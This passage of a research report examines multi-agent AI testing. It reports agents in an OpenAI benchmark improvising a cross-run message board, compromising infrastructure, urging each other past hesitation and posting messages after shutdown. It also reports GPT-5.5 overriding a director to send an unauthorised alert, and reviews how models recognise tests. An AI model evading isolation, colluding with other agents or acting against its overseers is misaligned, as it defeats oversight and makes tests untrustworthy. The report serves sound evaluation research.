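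The belief about the scorer lasted throughout the period METR studied, probably because agents could watch resets happen, but the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer, when the agent normally shut down. Some agents tried to get around this by setting up automatic messages to the board that would post after they had finished. One message revealed the start of the command that launched the scorer. METR doesn't describe any that showed the group whether an agent had passed.

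The belief was false, and it is an extreme case of the overlapping clues discussed earlier. Hundreds of agents got it from the same instructions and the same paper, so repeating it on the board added almost no evidence, though it may have made the belief look better supported than it was.

A shared error can skew a test result in either direction. Suppose the refunds agent posts that someone reads every log, when nobody does. The payments agent might then leave the password alone, making the team look safer than it is. Or the team might spend the test trying to hide its logs, as many of OpenAI's agents did, which would be behaviour that the error caused. A tester who blocks messages prevents the error from spreading, but can't stop five agents from each making it separately.

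### Agents that urged each other on, or held each other back

The board also changed agents' behaviour in ways that had little to do with the test. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code because its task did not cover outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. In another exchange, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked on the board for consent. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first dropped the plan.

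Colleagues can therefore push an agent either way, as in the shop example, but the reports don't show how often each happened. METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did. It also found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it. OpenAI quotes a few agents that refused.

METR could not tell how large the board's effect was, because it received transcripts only from agents that had used the board, not from the far larger number that never found it. The agents that found it may also have already been different, for instance by having harder tasks or more time.

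### OpenAI's account of the collaboration tool

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, which lets a model start a small number of helper agents, give them parts of its task and exchange information with them. OpenAI enables such features in some training and test samples, but in most settings it intends agents to stay isolated. The agents in the July tests had no official way to reach other runs and improvised a board instead. OpenAI says this took the models outside the typical distribution of situations it trains them in.

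The comparison is between the test and training, but the trade-off for testers depends on how the test differs from deployment. These differences are related, because the tool's absence from a test might seem unusual to a model that has it in both training and deployment. But OpenAI does not report that any agent remarked on the missing tool.

OpenAI has some evidence that its training contributed. It searched the reasoning from past training runs and found rare cases in which agents improvised channels even though the tool was switched off. In one run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit began when agents generalised from training with the tool, where collaboration helps them succeed. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* reports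 consistent evidence from a laboratory reproduction, in which telling a model that it had been trained to collaborate greatly increased its requests for help.

However, OpenAI also says that the main model trained during the weeks when agents were using the earlier board. So although the July board was unlike the collaboration OpenAI had intended to train, it resembled something that had occurred during training.

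About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders don't know how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so they can't tell whether agents running on the research model were more likely to seek out other agents or there were just more of them.

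It's also unclear whether supplying the tool would have prevented the board. The tool connects agents only within a team, whereas the board appealed to agents because those in other runs had already tried things. An agent with five helpers and an impossible task would still have had a reason to ask an agent in another run that had spent two days on the same problem.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

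ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, but these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that an OpenAI model had solved (0.93/198 against 0.07/700).

METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. The developers didn't intend this, but it is hard to know in advance whether a weakness is usable. An agent with such a task had no legitimate way to finish, so it searched its surroundings for another way and found the board. Agents that could reason for longer also joined the board more often, and OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow.

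These figures show only a correlation, but the explanation is plausible and fits the transcripts METR describes. It suggests that how well a barrier between runs holds depends partly on the tasks agents are given. A tester who removed the impossible tasks, or let agents report a task as broken and stop, would give them less reason to get around the barrier, without restricting any messages. OpenAI now plans to reward its models for stopping safely in such cases.

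### The production harness and system prompt

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the plain, general instructions it uses for testing research models with its production harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and production system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request). The production harness and prompt reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

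OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary and doesn't publish the underlying rates. Its technical report names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. The harness and the prompt also changed together, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered. The models may simply have followed instructions, since the Codex system prompt encourages them to stay within bounds. A change in how strongly they suspected a test is a less likely explanation, because a model could recognise the ExploitGym tasks used in both versions.

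This report earlier divided the gap between tested and deployed behaviour into a channel effect and a suspicion effect, assuming that the test copied everything else about deployment. OpenAI's July tests did not, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards to measure the most its models could do. If instructions and surrounding software can change a behaviour a hundredfold, they could hide any effect of closing a channel. A tester who wants to study the channel would first have to match the instructions and software to those used in deployment.

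### Whether the isolation gave the test away

The agents had enough clues that they were in a test without counting their isolation. Their tasks came from a public benchmark, they were looking for flags, and one of them cited the ExploitGym paper within an hour of the main board's first message. If an agent is already 99% sure that it is in a test, isolation would raise that probability only to 99.95%, even if isolation were 20 times as common in tests as in deployment. Any effect of that increase on the agent's behaviour would be too small to see in the transcripts.

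Nobody seems to have looked for such an effect either. METR ran twelve automated searches over its full set of transcripts, for things like deceiving humans, helping other agents and tampering with records. None was for agents that wondered why they were alone or took a missing tool as a sign of a test. One agent reacted to the board with "OH MY GOD!", so it evidently hadn't expected to find other agents, but that doesn't show it had found their absence suspicious.

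The agents' prompt might help settle the matter, for instance by showing whether OpenAI had told them they were working alone, but Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published it.

To find out whether the missing tool mattered, someone would have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 96 other reported incidents, rebuilding each one with a matched control that lacked only the cause named in the report. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when that cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. A similar test here would compare runs with and without the collaboration tool, using the same tasks, instructions and time limits. The tasks would also have to be ones that agents don't recognise, or the agents would suspect a test in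 nearly all runs, with or without the tool.

The case does strengthen the argument for isolating runs from one another, because the open route let one agent's discoveries and mistakes reach hundreds of others. A leaky barrier may hide a test less well than either an open or a closed one. On the board, agents found what they called exact duplicates, other agents with the same task, and some formed teams with them. OpenAI's agents already knew the benchmark, so they learned little from this. But a similar discovery could be enough to show the shop's agents that they were in a test. If the team in run 57 found a note from run 12 describing a shop with the same 40 customers and the same password in the same file, it would know that someone was running the shop repeatedly.

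## Experiments on what makes a model suspect a test

No published study appears to have restricted agents' messages, kept everything else the same, and measured whether the agents suspected a test. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed other things, such as the wording of a scenario, the tools in it, or whether the agent could reach a person. They suggest which details make a model suspicious and how much a single detail can matter.

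### How researchers measure suspicion

The simplest method is to count how often models state a suspicion. This misses unstated suspicions, but it can also overcount. Taraz and colleagues had a language model flag agents in their simulated workplace that seemed aware of a test, and it flagged 140 of 350. They then collected 3,768 sentences from those agents that seemed to express awareness, but the agents treated the workplace as constructed in only 38% of them. Many of the other sentences accurately described how the agents worked, such as "I'm event-driven". This check produced the count of 90 suspicious agents given earlier. Another 38 agents had noticed only that the environment was simulated, mostly because its clock moved forward whenever they used a tool.

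Keyword searches have the same problem. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a search of 1,680 runs for words such as "evaluator" and "simulation" mostly found remarks about the task itself. The shop's agents would cause many such false alarms, because programmers often discuss software tests.

Counts of suspicion may not be comparable across models. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, could read all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning but only summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's, and for GPT-5.5 they sometimes had neither. A low count for GPT-5.5 could therefore mean only that less of its reasoning was visible. The choice of judge matters too. Opus 5 agreed well with a human's ratings of 65 transcripts when it scored only awareness (a rank correlation of 0.82), while GPT-5.4, which scored about forty qualities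 in one pass, hardly agreed with the human (0.16).

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it is being tested, which is called prompted classification. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from early 2025, describes an experiment that asked questions such as "Is this an evaluation?" after each scenario. The answers depended so much on the phrasing that the researchers tried 162 versions and averaged the results. A reader of the report later tried two of the questions on Anthropic's internal Claude Code traffic. With one, Claude Sonnet 4 called 94 of 100 prompts real on all three attempts. The other produced many more false positives, even for sessions that were plainly ordinary work.

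Asking a model whether it is being tested can also suggest the idea to it. The answer shows what the model can work out when prompted, but an agent working on a refund bug may never consider the possibility.

The *realism win rate* is how often a model picks the test when researchers show it one transcript from a test and one from real use and ask which is more realistic. This avoids relying on a single yes-or-no answer. A rate of 50% means that the model can't tell the two apart, and a rate near zero means that it almost always can. Ahlqvist and colleagues used a copy of the tested model as the judge and compared each test with 20 real chats and 20 real Claude Code sessions.

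This measure can reveal an ability that a model never mentions, but it gives the judge an unrealistic advantage. The judge sees a complete transcript next to a real one, while an agent in the middle of a task has neither. The judge may also recognise a test by what the agent did in it, for example if agents misbehave only in the test transcripts. To prevent this, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compared tests with 30 real sessions, 10 of which contained misaligned behaviour.

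The win rate also sets a minimum for the total variation distance, the measure introduced earlier of how different tests and deployments look. If the distance is d, the two kinds of transcript have a share 1 − d in common. With probability (1 − d)², both transcripts in a pair come from this common part, where the judge can only guess and so picks the test half the time. The win rate is therefore at least (1 − d)²/2, which gives

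total variation distance ≥ 1 − √(2 × win rate)

A win rate of 10% implies a distance of at least 0.55, and a win rate of 26% implies at least 0.28. The true distance could be larger, because a better judge might notice differences that this one missed.

Finally, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on a model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated benchmark questions from real chats in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. The AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. This internal difference did not reliably predict whether a model would mention a test. It also may not show that the model recognised a test, because the benchmark questions included school mathematics problems and a probe could have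 picked up the subject matter.

### Which details look like a test

Models have been able to tell many tests from real use since at least 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The interim report from the same project includes an estimate of which details models relied on.

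Its three authors rated 198 prompts and transcripts for realism, then compared their ratings with those of several models. Ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with the human ratings at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agents' transcripts. The authors then listed features that models had mentioned as signs of a test, had another model label which of these features each scenario had, and fitted a regression that drops features with little predictive value.

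In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, and typing errors made a prompt look real. In agent transcripts, simplified tools and placeholder file names such as "foo/bar.py" looked artificial, while changes of plan halfway through the task and back-and-forth with the user looked real. Requests that involved ethics looked like tests in both chats and agent transcripts.

The last finding suggests that a communication restriction could raise suspicion by removing something that looks real, even if agents don't notice the restriction. The shop's agents might find a quiet board more artificial than one full of arguments about rounding. But the exchanges in the study were with users, not other agents, and the regression shows only which features occur together with suspicion. Formal system prompts were also associated with agents' transcripts looking real, which the paper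 attributes to the one tool that had generated most of its "real" examples.

To learn whether a detail causes suspicion, researchers have to vary it themselves. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 scenarios, such as an assistant handling office email, and randomly varied 12 features independently of one another. They wanted to know what makes models act against people's wishes, but they also measured how the features affected stated suspicion in three Claude 4.5 models. They counted a transcript as suspicious if the model concluded that it was in a test or seriously considered the possibility.

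Järviniemi and colleagues' regression multiplies the odds of stated suspicion by a separate factor for each feature. A factor of 2, for example, would raise a 30% rate of suspicion to 46%. Conflicts between the AI's goals and the company's, and threats to replace the AI, changed the odds by a factor of 2 at most. The researchers had expected these features to have the largest effects because the scenarios discussed them at length, but subtler features, such as whether someone would check the AI's work, had effects of similar size.

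The differences between whole scenarios were much larger. Opus 4.5 voiced suspicion in 69% of transcripts from one email scenario but only 2% from a scenario where it sorted Slack messages for a chief executive, a difference in odds of about 90 times. A model's suspicion seems to depend on many details together, which makes it hard to predict the effect of changing one.

One of the 12 features resembled a communication restriction. It determined whether an unsanctioned action would achieve anything. In some scenarios, the researchers implemented it with a notice that a person would review emails to outside addresses before they went out, which could delay them by a day. In others, they implemented it in unrelated ways, such as adding a meeting to the user's calendar. The feature affected suspicion about as much as goal conflicts and threats did, but the researchers reported only one combined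 effect, so the effect of the email review alone is unknown.

Closing the shop's message board would help the tester overall if closures were only twice as common in tests as in deployment. By the earlier calculation, each isolated agent would then put the probability of a test at 31%, compared with 78% if the five agents pooled their clues. But the factor of two in the regression only weakly supports this assumption, because it describes how often models voice suspicion across many runs rather than how much one agent's belief changes. A missing message board could also be a more distinctive sign of a test than a goal conflict.

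*Instrumental Choices* suggests that obstacles may make a model suspect a test. Clear statements of test awareness were concentrated in runs that blocked a Gemini Pro model's path, and the model usually also refused the task or finished it safely. A closed board is also an obstacle, so it might have a similar effect. This is worth testing, but the paper's results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because the pattern appeared mainly in one model and the search couldn't cover encrypted reasoning.

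### Matching the tools that agents have in deployment

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested whether more realistic surroundings make a test harder to recognise. They used Petri, a program in which one model, the auditor, tests another. The auditor writes the user's messages and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. The team cites two earlier signs that these audits look artificial. Kirk and colleagues found that some models voiced suspicion in 17–21% of audits, and Kissane and colleagues found that models judged audits less realistic than real transcripts 95% of the time.

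As one remedy, they ran the tested model inside the harness it would have in deployment: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI. This made the tools, standing instructions and automatic reminders real, but the auditor still invented the tools' outputs. They tried this on 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each.

| Tested model | Realism win rate, ordinary audit | Realism win rate, real harness |
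| :- | :- | :- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the improvements for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. For Sonnet 4.6, the visible tools and instructions made a difference. The other four models still recognised the audit about 97% of the time, so they must have relied mostly on other cues.

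A Claude Code agent in a team has a tool for messaging its teammates, so removing that tool would be the same kind of change. But the harness replaced all the tools and instructions at once, and nobody has measured the effect of removing a single tool. Stated suspicion stayed about the same with the harness, even for Sonnet 4.6, so a tester who relied on that measure alone would have concluded that the harness made no difference.

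The other remedy, *critique refinement*, changes what the auditor writes. The auditor drafts its next action, and a copy of the tested model explains what makes the draft look like a test. The auditor then revises the draft, and another copy chooses the more realistic version. In the main experiment, the auditor did this twice for each of four drafts, and the four resulting versions were then compared to select one. Across all 149 scenarios, which weren't limited to coding, Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 10% to 26%, Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 14% to 23%, Opus 4.8's from 2% to 7% and GPT-5.5's from 1% to 6%. The models also voiced less suspicion, though GPT-5.5 had rarely voiced any before.

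The measures can disagree widely. GPT-5.5 almost never said that it was in a test, but when asked to compare an ordinary audit with a real transcript, it identified the audit 99% of the time. It may have recognised the audits without saying so, or it may have noticed the difference only when asked. Neither measure can distinguish between these explanations, which have very different consequences for a tester.

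Combining both remedies gave the highest win rate for every model in the coding scenarios, but GPT-5.5 reached only 9%. Part of the remaining gap comes from the tasks, since few real users give an agent the chance to sabotage a competitor. To remove this factor, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared the result with the original. Neither remedy alone brought Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to a win rate of 20%, so the simulated surroundings still revealed the test even when the task was ordinary.

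Whether a tester closes the board may therefore matter little at present, as it did for OpenAI's agents, which already knew their benchmark. The restriction becomes a more important clue as testers remove other clues to the test, so a result from today's tests may not hold for more realistic ones.

Critique refinement has the side effect of letting copies of the tested model shape the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues point out that this gives the copies an opportunity to collude. The researchers saw no sign that any copy had considered colluding, but they did not study the question.

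### When the agent can reach a person

More realistic audits also changed how the models behaved. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score each transcript for concerning behaviour. Under critique refinement, the scores rose for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests in ordinary audits but more often went along with harmful requests that came up gradually in routine work.

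Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the ordinary audits consisted of drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. Ten of its 21 transcripts that scored at least 5 out of 10 had their highest rating for this kind of behaviour. GPT-5.5 typically took these steps when wrongdoing was documented, it had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and it had no one to turn to. These conditions didn't occur together in the realistic audits, where GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the channel it had. The number of transcripts with a high rating for acting on its own initiative fell from 13 in the ordinary audits to 5 in the realistic ones.

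In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station and could send an alert that would reach the regulator. In the ordinary audit, it found that emissions had repeatedly exceeded the limit and that the company had reported false figures. It alerted the regulator and refused a superintendent's order to cancel the alert, but stood down when the regional director told it to. Someone then said that the company would submit another false report within the hour and told GPT-5.5 to "take appropriate action". The model overrode the director and sent a second alert.

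In the realistic audit, emissions stayed within the permit, the plant manager was available, and nobody ordered GPT-5.5 to do anything. The model sent one alert through the authorised interface, stating that emissions were within the permit, and left management to decide which readings to report to the regulator.

This is the closest these experiments come to testing the effect of losing a channel. If agents act on their own because they can't ask anyone, a test that cuts them off could make them look more dangerous than they would be in deployment. For example, the shop's refunds agent might find signs that an employee is stealing from customers. If the board is closed, it can't ask the reviewing agent what to do there, and might email the bank instead.

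But the power station comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing contact, because the evidence of wrongdoing, the orders and the urgency changed too. In Sonnet 4.6's realistic version of the scenario, every manager was out of reach, and Sonnet 4.6 alerted the regulator. But the emissions had also crossed the threshold, and the only operator in the control room had asked the model to act. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that they can't tell whether GPT-5.5 would have done the same, because each model's realistic audits developed differently.

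Critique refinement also tends to make audits drift from what they were meant to test, and it did so most for GPT-5.5. This drift can't explain the whole change, since GPT-5.5's scores fell by almost the same amount in audits that stayed close to their instructions. To isolate the effect of the missing contact, an experimenter would have to keep the agent's evidence, orders and deadline the same and vary only whether the manager replied.

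### Simulated colleagues and broken connections

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues built simplified versions of four steps of the July 2026 incident and ran each one 64 times per model. Each run had only one agent. When a step needed other agents, a program left notes in a shared folder that appeared to come from them.

Agents often considered that they might be in a test. Most commonly, they thought someone had given them an impossible task to see whether they would invent an answer. In the transcript mentioned earlier, where GLM 5.2 took a broken connection as a sign of a benchmark, it thought the benchmark might measure whether it used the connection correctly, gave up or made up the data.

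The agent took the task for a test of creative problem-solving and tried routes that were off limits, so its suspicion made its behaviour worse. A broken channel can therefore lead an agent to suspect a test and then misbehave more, whereas testers usually worry that suspicion will make an agent behave well. Slocum and colleagues do not think awareness was the main cause of the misbehaviour they saw, since nearly all agents attempted to cheat. They report no matched runs with a working connection, so the transcript can't be used to estimate how often such a fault causes suspicion.

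Models differed greatly in how much attention they paid to other agents. In the step where agents could share what they had found, GLM 5.2 reasoned about the others in only 2% of runs, even when it had seen clear signs of them. The newer GLM 5.3 did so in 92%. The effect of a restriction probably also depends on this attention, because an agent that ignores the others is unlikely to wonder why they have stopped communicating.

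On rare occasions, GLM 5.3 became suspicious and warned the other agents that parts of the environment seemed simulated. The refunds agent's post about the 40 rows was an invented example, but these warnings show that a current model can write a similar one without being told to. Blocking messages would have stopped the warnings. In this experiment they couldn't make other agents suspicious, because those agents didn't exist. Slocum and colleagues suggest that real agents could build a shared memory from such warnings.

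Simulated colleagues may make an agent suspect a test if their notes seem scripted. Colleagues controlled by a model can also arouse suspicion. In the workplace used by Taraz et al., a model controlled every colleague, and the agent chairing the discussion suspected a test in 26 of 70 runs. In 23 of those runs, it doubted that the people or the company were real. Letting agents communicate can therefore add clues beyond those they deliberately share.

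*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a case in which isolating agents appears to have reduced their suspicion. In early runs of an experiment with a simulated island, some agents found parallel runs and began interacting with them. Others inferred from the folder names and layout that they were experimental subjects, and began writing notes about what the experiment was testing. The researchers then put each agent in its own sandbox, which they say solved these problems. They give no counts, and the sandbox hid the folders and source code as well as the other runs, so it is unclear how much separating the agents contributed.

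An experiment on communication restrictions could borrow a method from *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which compares how models respond to the same prompt when different short notes precede it. One note states that the conversation is a safety evaluation. Another says only that responses are logged to improve the service, which lets researchers separate the effect of being tested from the effect of being watched. In the shop, the experiment could compare an open board with a closed one, and with an open board when another tool, such as the calendar, is missing. If removing the calendar made the agents just as suspicious as closing the board, the cause would be losing a tool rather than losing contact with one another.

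## Experiments on rewriting, shortening and removing messages

Restricting messages can change how well a team works even if no agent suspects a test. Researchers have measured this by giving similar teams the same tasks but different ways to communicate. The restriction made no measurable difference in some tasks, but in one game teams usually succeeded and isolated agents never did. A tester therefore can't correct for the effect with a fixed adjustment.

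### Paraphrasing in a simulated software company

The main experiment on paraphrasing used ChatDev, a system in which agents act as the staff of a software company. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report how well ChatDev teams wrote five games, with ten runs of each game under three conditions. In the first, messages arrived unchanged. In the second, context-free paraphrasing, a rewriter rephrased each message without knowing what it was part of. In the third, context-aware paraphrasing, the rewriter also received context, which should have helped it keep important details. The table shows how many runs passed and how many failed; the rest partly succeeded.

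| Game | Passes, no paraphrasing | Passes, context-free | Passes, context-aware | Failures, no paraphrasing | Failures, context-free | Failures, context-aware |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Painter | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| WordExpand | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| MazeGenerator | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2048 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Poker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| All five games | 15 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 30 | 33 |

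When messages were paraphrased without context, passes fell from 15 of 50 runs to 4, and failures rose from 16 to 30. Giving the rewriter context made no clear difference, with 3 passes and 33 failures. A drop from 15 passes to 4 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But ten runs per game is a small sample, and two games account for much of the decline. Painter accounted for seven of the eleven passes lost under context-free paraphrasing. Poker never fully passed, but its failures rose from three to ten. The number of failures in the game 2048 hardly changed.

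The results date from 2024, when the same project ran most of its other tests on GPT-4 and weaker models. Current models may paraphrase more faithfully and handle odd wording better, so the loss could be smaller.

*Secret Collusion*, the 2024 blog post that presented these results, explains one way rewriting can do harm. If the rewriter changes the meaning of a message and the sender doesn't see the new version, the two agents remember different conversations. Suppose the refunds agent asks a colleague to round each item on a receipt, and the rewriter changes this to a request to round the total. The colleague rounds the total and reports that it has finished. The refunds agent then finds the items unchanged and looks for a nonexistent bug. The rewriter could change meanings safely only if it knew the task and the team's progress in detail, which the post says may be impossible in practice.

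Despite this cost, paraphrasing did not remove all hidden signalling between agents, a limit that *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) also reports.

### Teams that lose little without messages

Two studies of coding agents found that cutting off messages made little difference. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent added a different feature to its own copy of the same code, and the researchers merged the two copies and tested both features. They ran five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without a messaging tool. Removing the tool did not significantly change any model's success rate.

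The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. For four of the five models, messages reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two agents make incompatible edits to the same lines. But agents were better at agreeing on who would edit which lines than on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines but still failed because the agents never discussed which parameter values to use.

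In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used newer models and separated the effect of having a channel from that of knowing that a colleague exists. They gave each agent in a pair its own request. In contradictory tasks, the two requests required changes to the same code that would clash if combined as they were. In complementary tasks, the agents' work had to fit together, for example by passing data in the same format. The table shows how often the combined code met both requests. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 tasks, and the figures for open-weight models are averages over six set-ups on 155 tasks.

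| What the agents had | Contradictory, Opus 4.8 | Contradictory, open-weight | Complementary, Opus 4.8 | Complementary, open-weight |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No knowledge of each other | 16% | 19% | 57% | 53% |
| Knowledge of a colleague, but no channel | 26% | 19% | 60% | 58% |
| A shared file for messages | 20% | 24% | 63% | 66% |
| A channel and each other's request | 56% | 48% | 83% | 71% |
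| One agent with both requests | 62% | 60% | 86% | 72% |

The second and third rows show how closing a channel would affect results. The open-weight models did 5 to 8 percentage points worse without one, a small but statistically reliable loss. On contradictory tasks, Opus 4.8 did slightly better without the file, but by only a few tasks. Among ordinary channels, it did best when each agent had an inbox and instructions to settle every change with its colleague before continuing, scoring 32% on contradictory tasks and 77% on complementary ones.

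Agents did much better when the researchers gave each one the other's request, which the agents could have shared themselves. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents usually discussed the right topics, but some read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't carry it out. Blocking messages lowered these teams' performance only a little, partly because they used messages badly when they had them. The drop in performance may therefore grow as models get better at working together.

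The first two rows also matter to a tester who closes a channel, because instructions that still mention colleagues could reveal the restriction. Telling agents about an unreachable colleague did not significantly change Opus 4.8's performance, and it made a significant difference in only two of the six open-weight set-ups, both on complementary tasks. A tester could probably remove the mention along with the channel without reducing performance much further, at least for pairs of agents.

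When one agent finished before the other started, Opus 4.8 met both contradictory requests in 54% of tasks without any messages, because the second agent could see the first one's code. But more information sometimes made the work worse. When the second agent could also see the edit history, it overwrote the first agent's work in 30% of handovers, up from 15%. Transcripts suggest that it often mistook the first agent's edits for failed attempts at its own request.

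### Teams that depend on messages

Communication helped far more in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, where Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) compared teams of communicating agents with the same number of isolated agents. Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each was allowed the same number of moves. Team members shared files, a message log and a record of scores.

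Teams of five solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five isolated agents. It would take 33 isolated agents to match a team. The gain came from only four of the 25 games. In one of them, LP85, 13 of 20 teams succeeded, while none of 64 isolated agents did.

Messages can let one agent succeed with an idea that another couldn't make work. In a task that involved packing shapes into a box, an agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most other pieces, but its program was too slow to benefit. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's message, without reading its code, and made it work. The idea fits in one sentence, so a faithful paraphrase or a moderate length limit would probably have preserved it, whereas isolating the agents would have kept it from reaching the second one.

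Communication did not always help. In 7 of the 25 games, teams got less far on average than the best of five isolated agents, though always by less than one level. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's allowance of moves among five teammates in two games, the team did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, two agents that communicated did no better than two that worked alone.

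The researchers conclude that teams benefit when each agent has enough time to explore and can check whether a colleague's discovery is an improvement. The coding pairs may have gained so little because each agent could see only its own half of the work and couldn't check whether the two halves fit together. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that teams tend to do well on work they can divide up, but that communication can slow them down when every step depends on the last. It describes the overall evidence on teams as mixed.

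### Shorter messages and fewer links

*CollabSim* (2026) found that agents with limited communication don't reliably use it for what matters most. The study reduced the bandwidth available to agents in several joint tasks, and cooperation generally declined. In one task, Map Task, communication became less efficient in seven of eight settings. Agents sometimes seemed to compensate, such as by accepting more of each other's offers in a trading game. Agents that know about a limit may therefore leave out the important part of a message themselves, just as the 60-character cap cut the refunds agent's request about rounding.

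The form of a message can matter as much as its length. In experiments where each agent held part of the evidence, *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* found that teams made worse predictions when agents reported only a probability. The loss was close to what information theory predicts. If the refunds agent posts "70% likely that the bug is in refund.py", its colleagues can't tell whether its evidence is new or the same as theirs. Short messages did not always hurt, though. When agents needed to know a colleague's question before they could pick the relevant evidence, letting the colleague ask first improved predictions, but a compact summary sent once could do just as well.

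A tester can also limit which agents may write to which. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) estimates a critical number of links per agent for teams built on four model families. When agents chose what to share, teams needed more links, and the increase was larger for models that reported fewer of their experimental results (a correlation of −0.91). With only four model families, the exact figure deserves little weight, but the result suggests that restrictions could compound one another. If redaction makes reports less complete, a team may need more links while the tester is removing them.

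### How a restricted test can understate danger

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a team of agents could break into a company's network, and paraphrases the agents' messages to stop them from agreeing in code to hide their ability. Suppose paraphrasing does as much damage as it did in ChatDev, cutting the team's success rate from 30% to 8%. In a test of ten runs, the team with unaltered messages would succeed at least once 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). With paraphrasing, it would fail all ten runs 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). The developer could then conclude that the team lacks the ability and release it with unaltered messages, even though it would then succeed in about three of every ten attempts.

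Even a much longer test of isolated agents could give the wrong answer. Single agents failed all 64 attempts at LP85, which puts the usual 95% upper limit on one agent's success rate at about 4.6%. At that limit, at least one of five isolated agents would succeed 21% of the time. The teams of five succeeded 65% of the time, so a developer who had tested agents alone and allowed for sampling error would still have greatly underestimated the teams.

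Breaking into software is probably one of the tasks where communication helps, because an agent can check whether an attack works. Park and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that coordinating agents found more software vulnerabilities than isolated ones, although the coordinating agents also used more computation and searched more widely. METR's judgement that OpenAI's agents achieved more together than one could have alone also supports this. Still, a restricted test doesn't set a firm lower limit on what a team can do, because communication may slow agents down when they have little time, and the restricted team may then look more capable than the deployed one.

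A test of harmful coordination can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the payments agent uses the password and asks the database agent to delete the entry in a particular log file. The rewriter leaves out the file's name, and the database agent deletes the wrong entry. If the tester checks only whether the original entry is still there, they will find no cover-up, though both agents were willing to carry one out. In deployment, the database agent would have received the file name. Reading the messages would reveal the attempt in this case, but not if the payments agent had expected the rewriter to garble its request and so never sent it.

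### Whether the agents noticed

These experiments measured how well teams worked. They do not show whether any agent noticed that its messages were restricted, or took the restriction as a sign of a test. ChatDev agents may have found other agents' wording strange, or may only have misunderstood it.

Mediratta and colleagues came closest to testing whether restricting communication makes agents suspect a test. They gave the same models the same tasks with and without a way to message each other, and in both conditions the agents knew they had a colleague. A researcher could search the transcripts for remarks about being tested and compare the two conditions. The comparison might show little, because half of each task came from a public benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which the agents may have recognised whether or not they could message each other.

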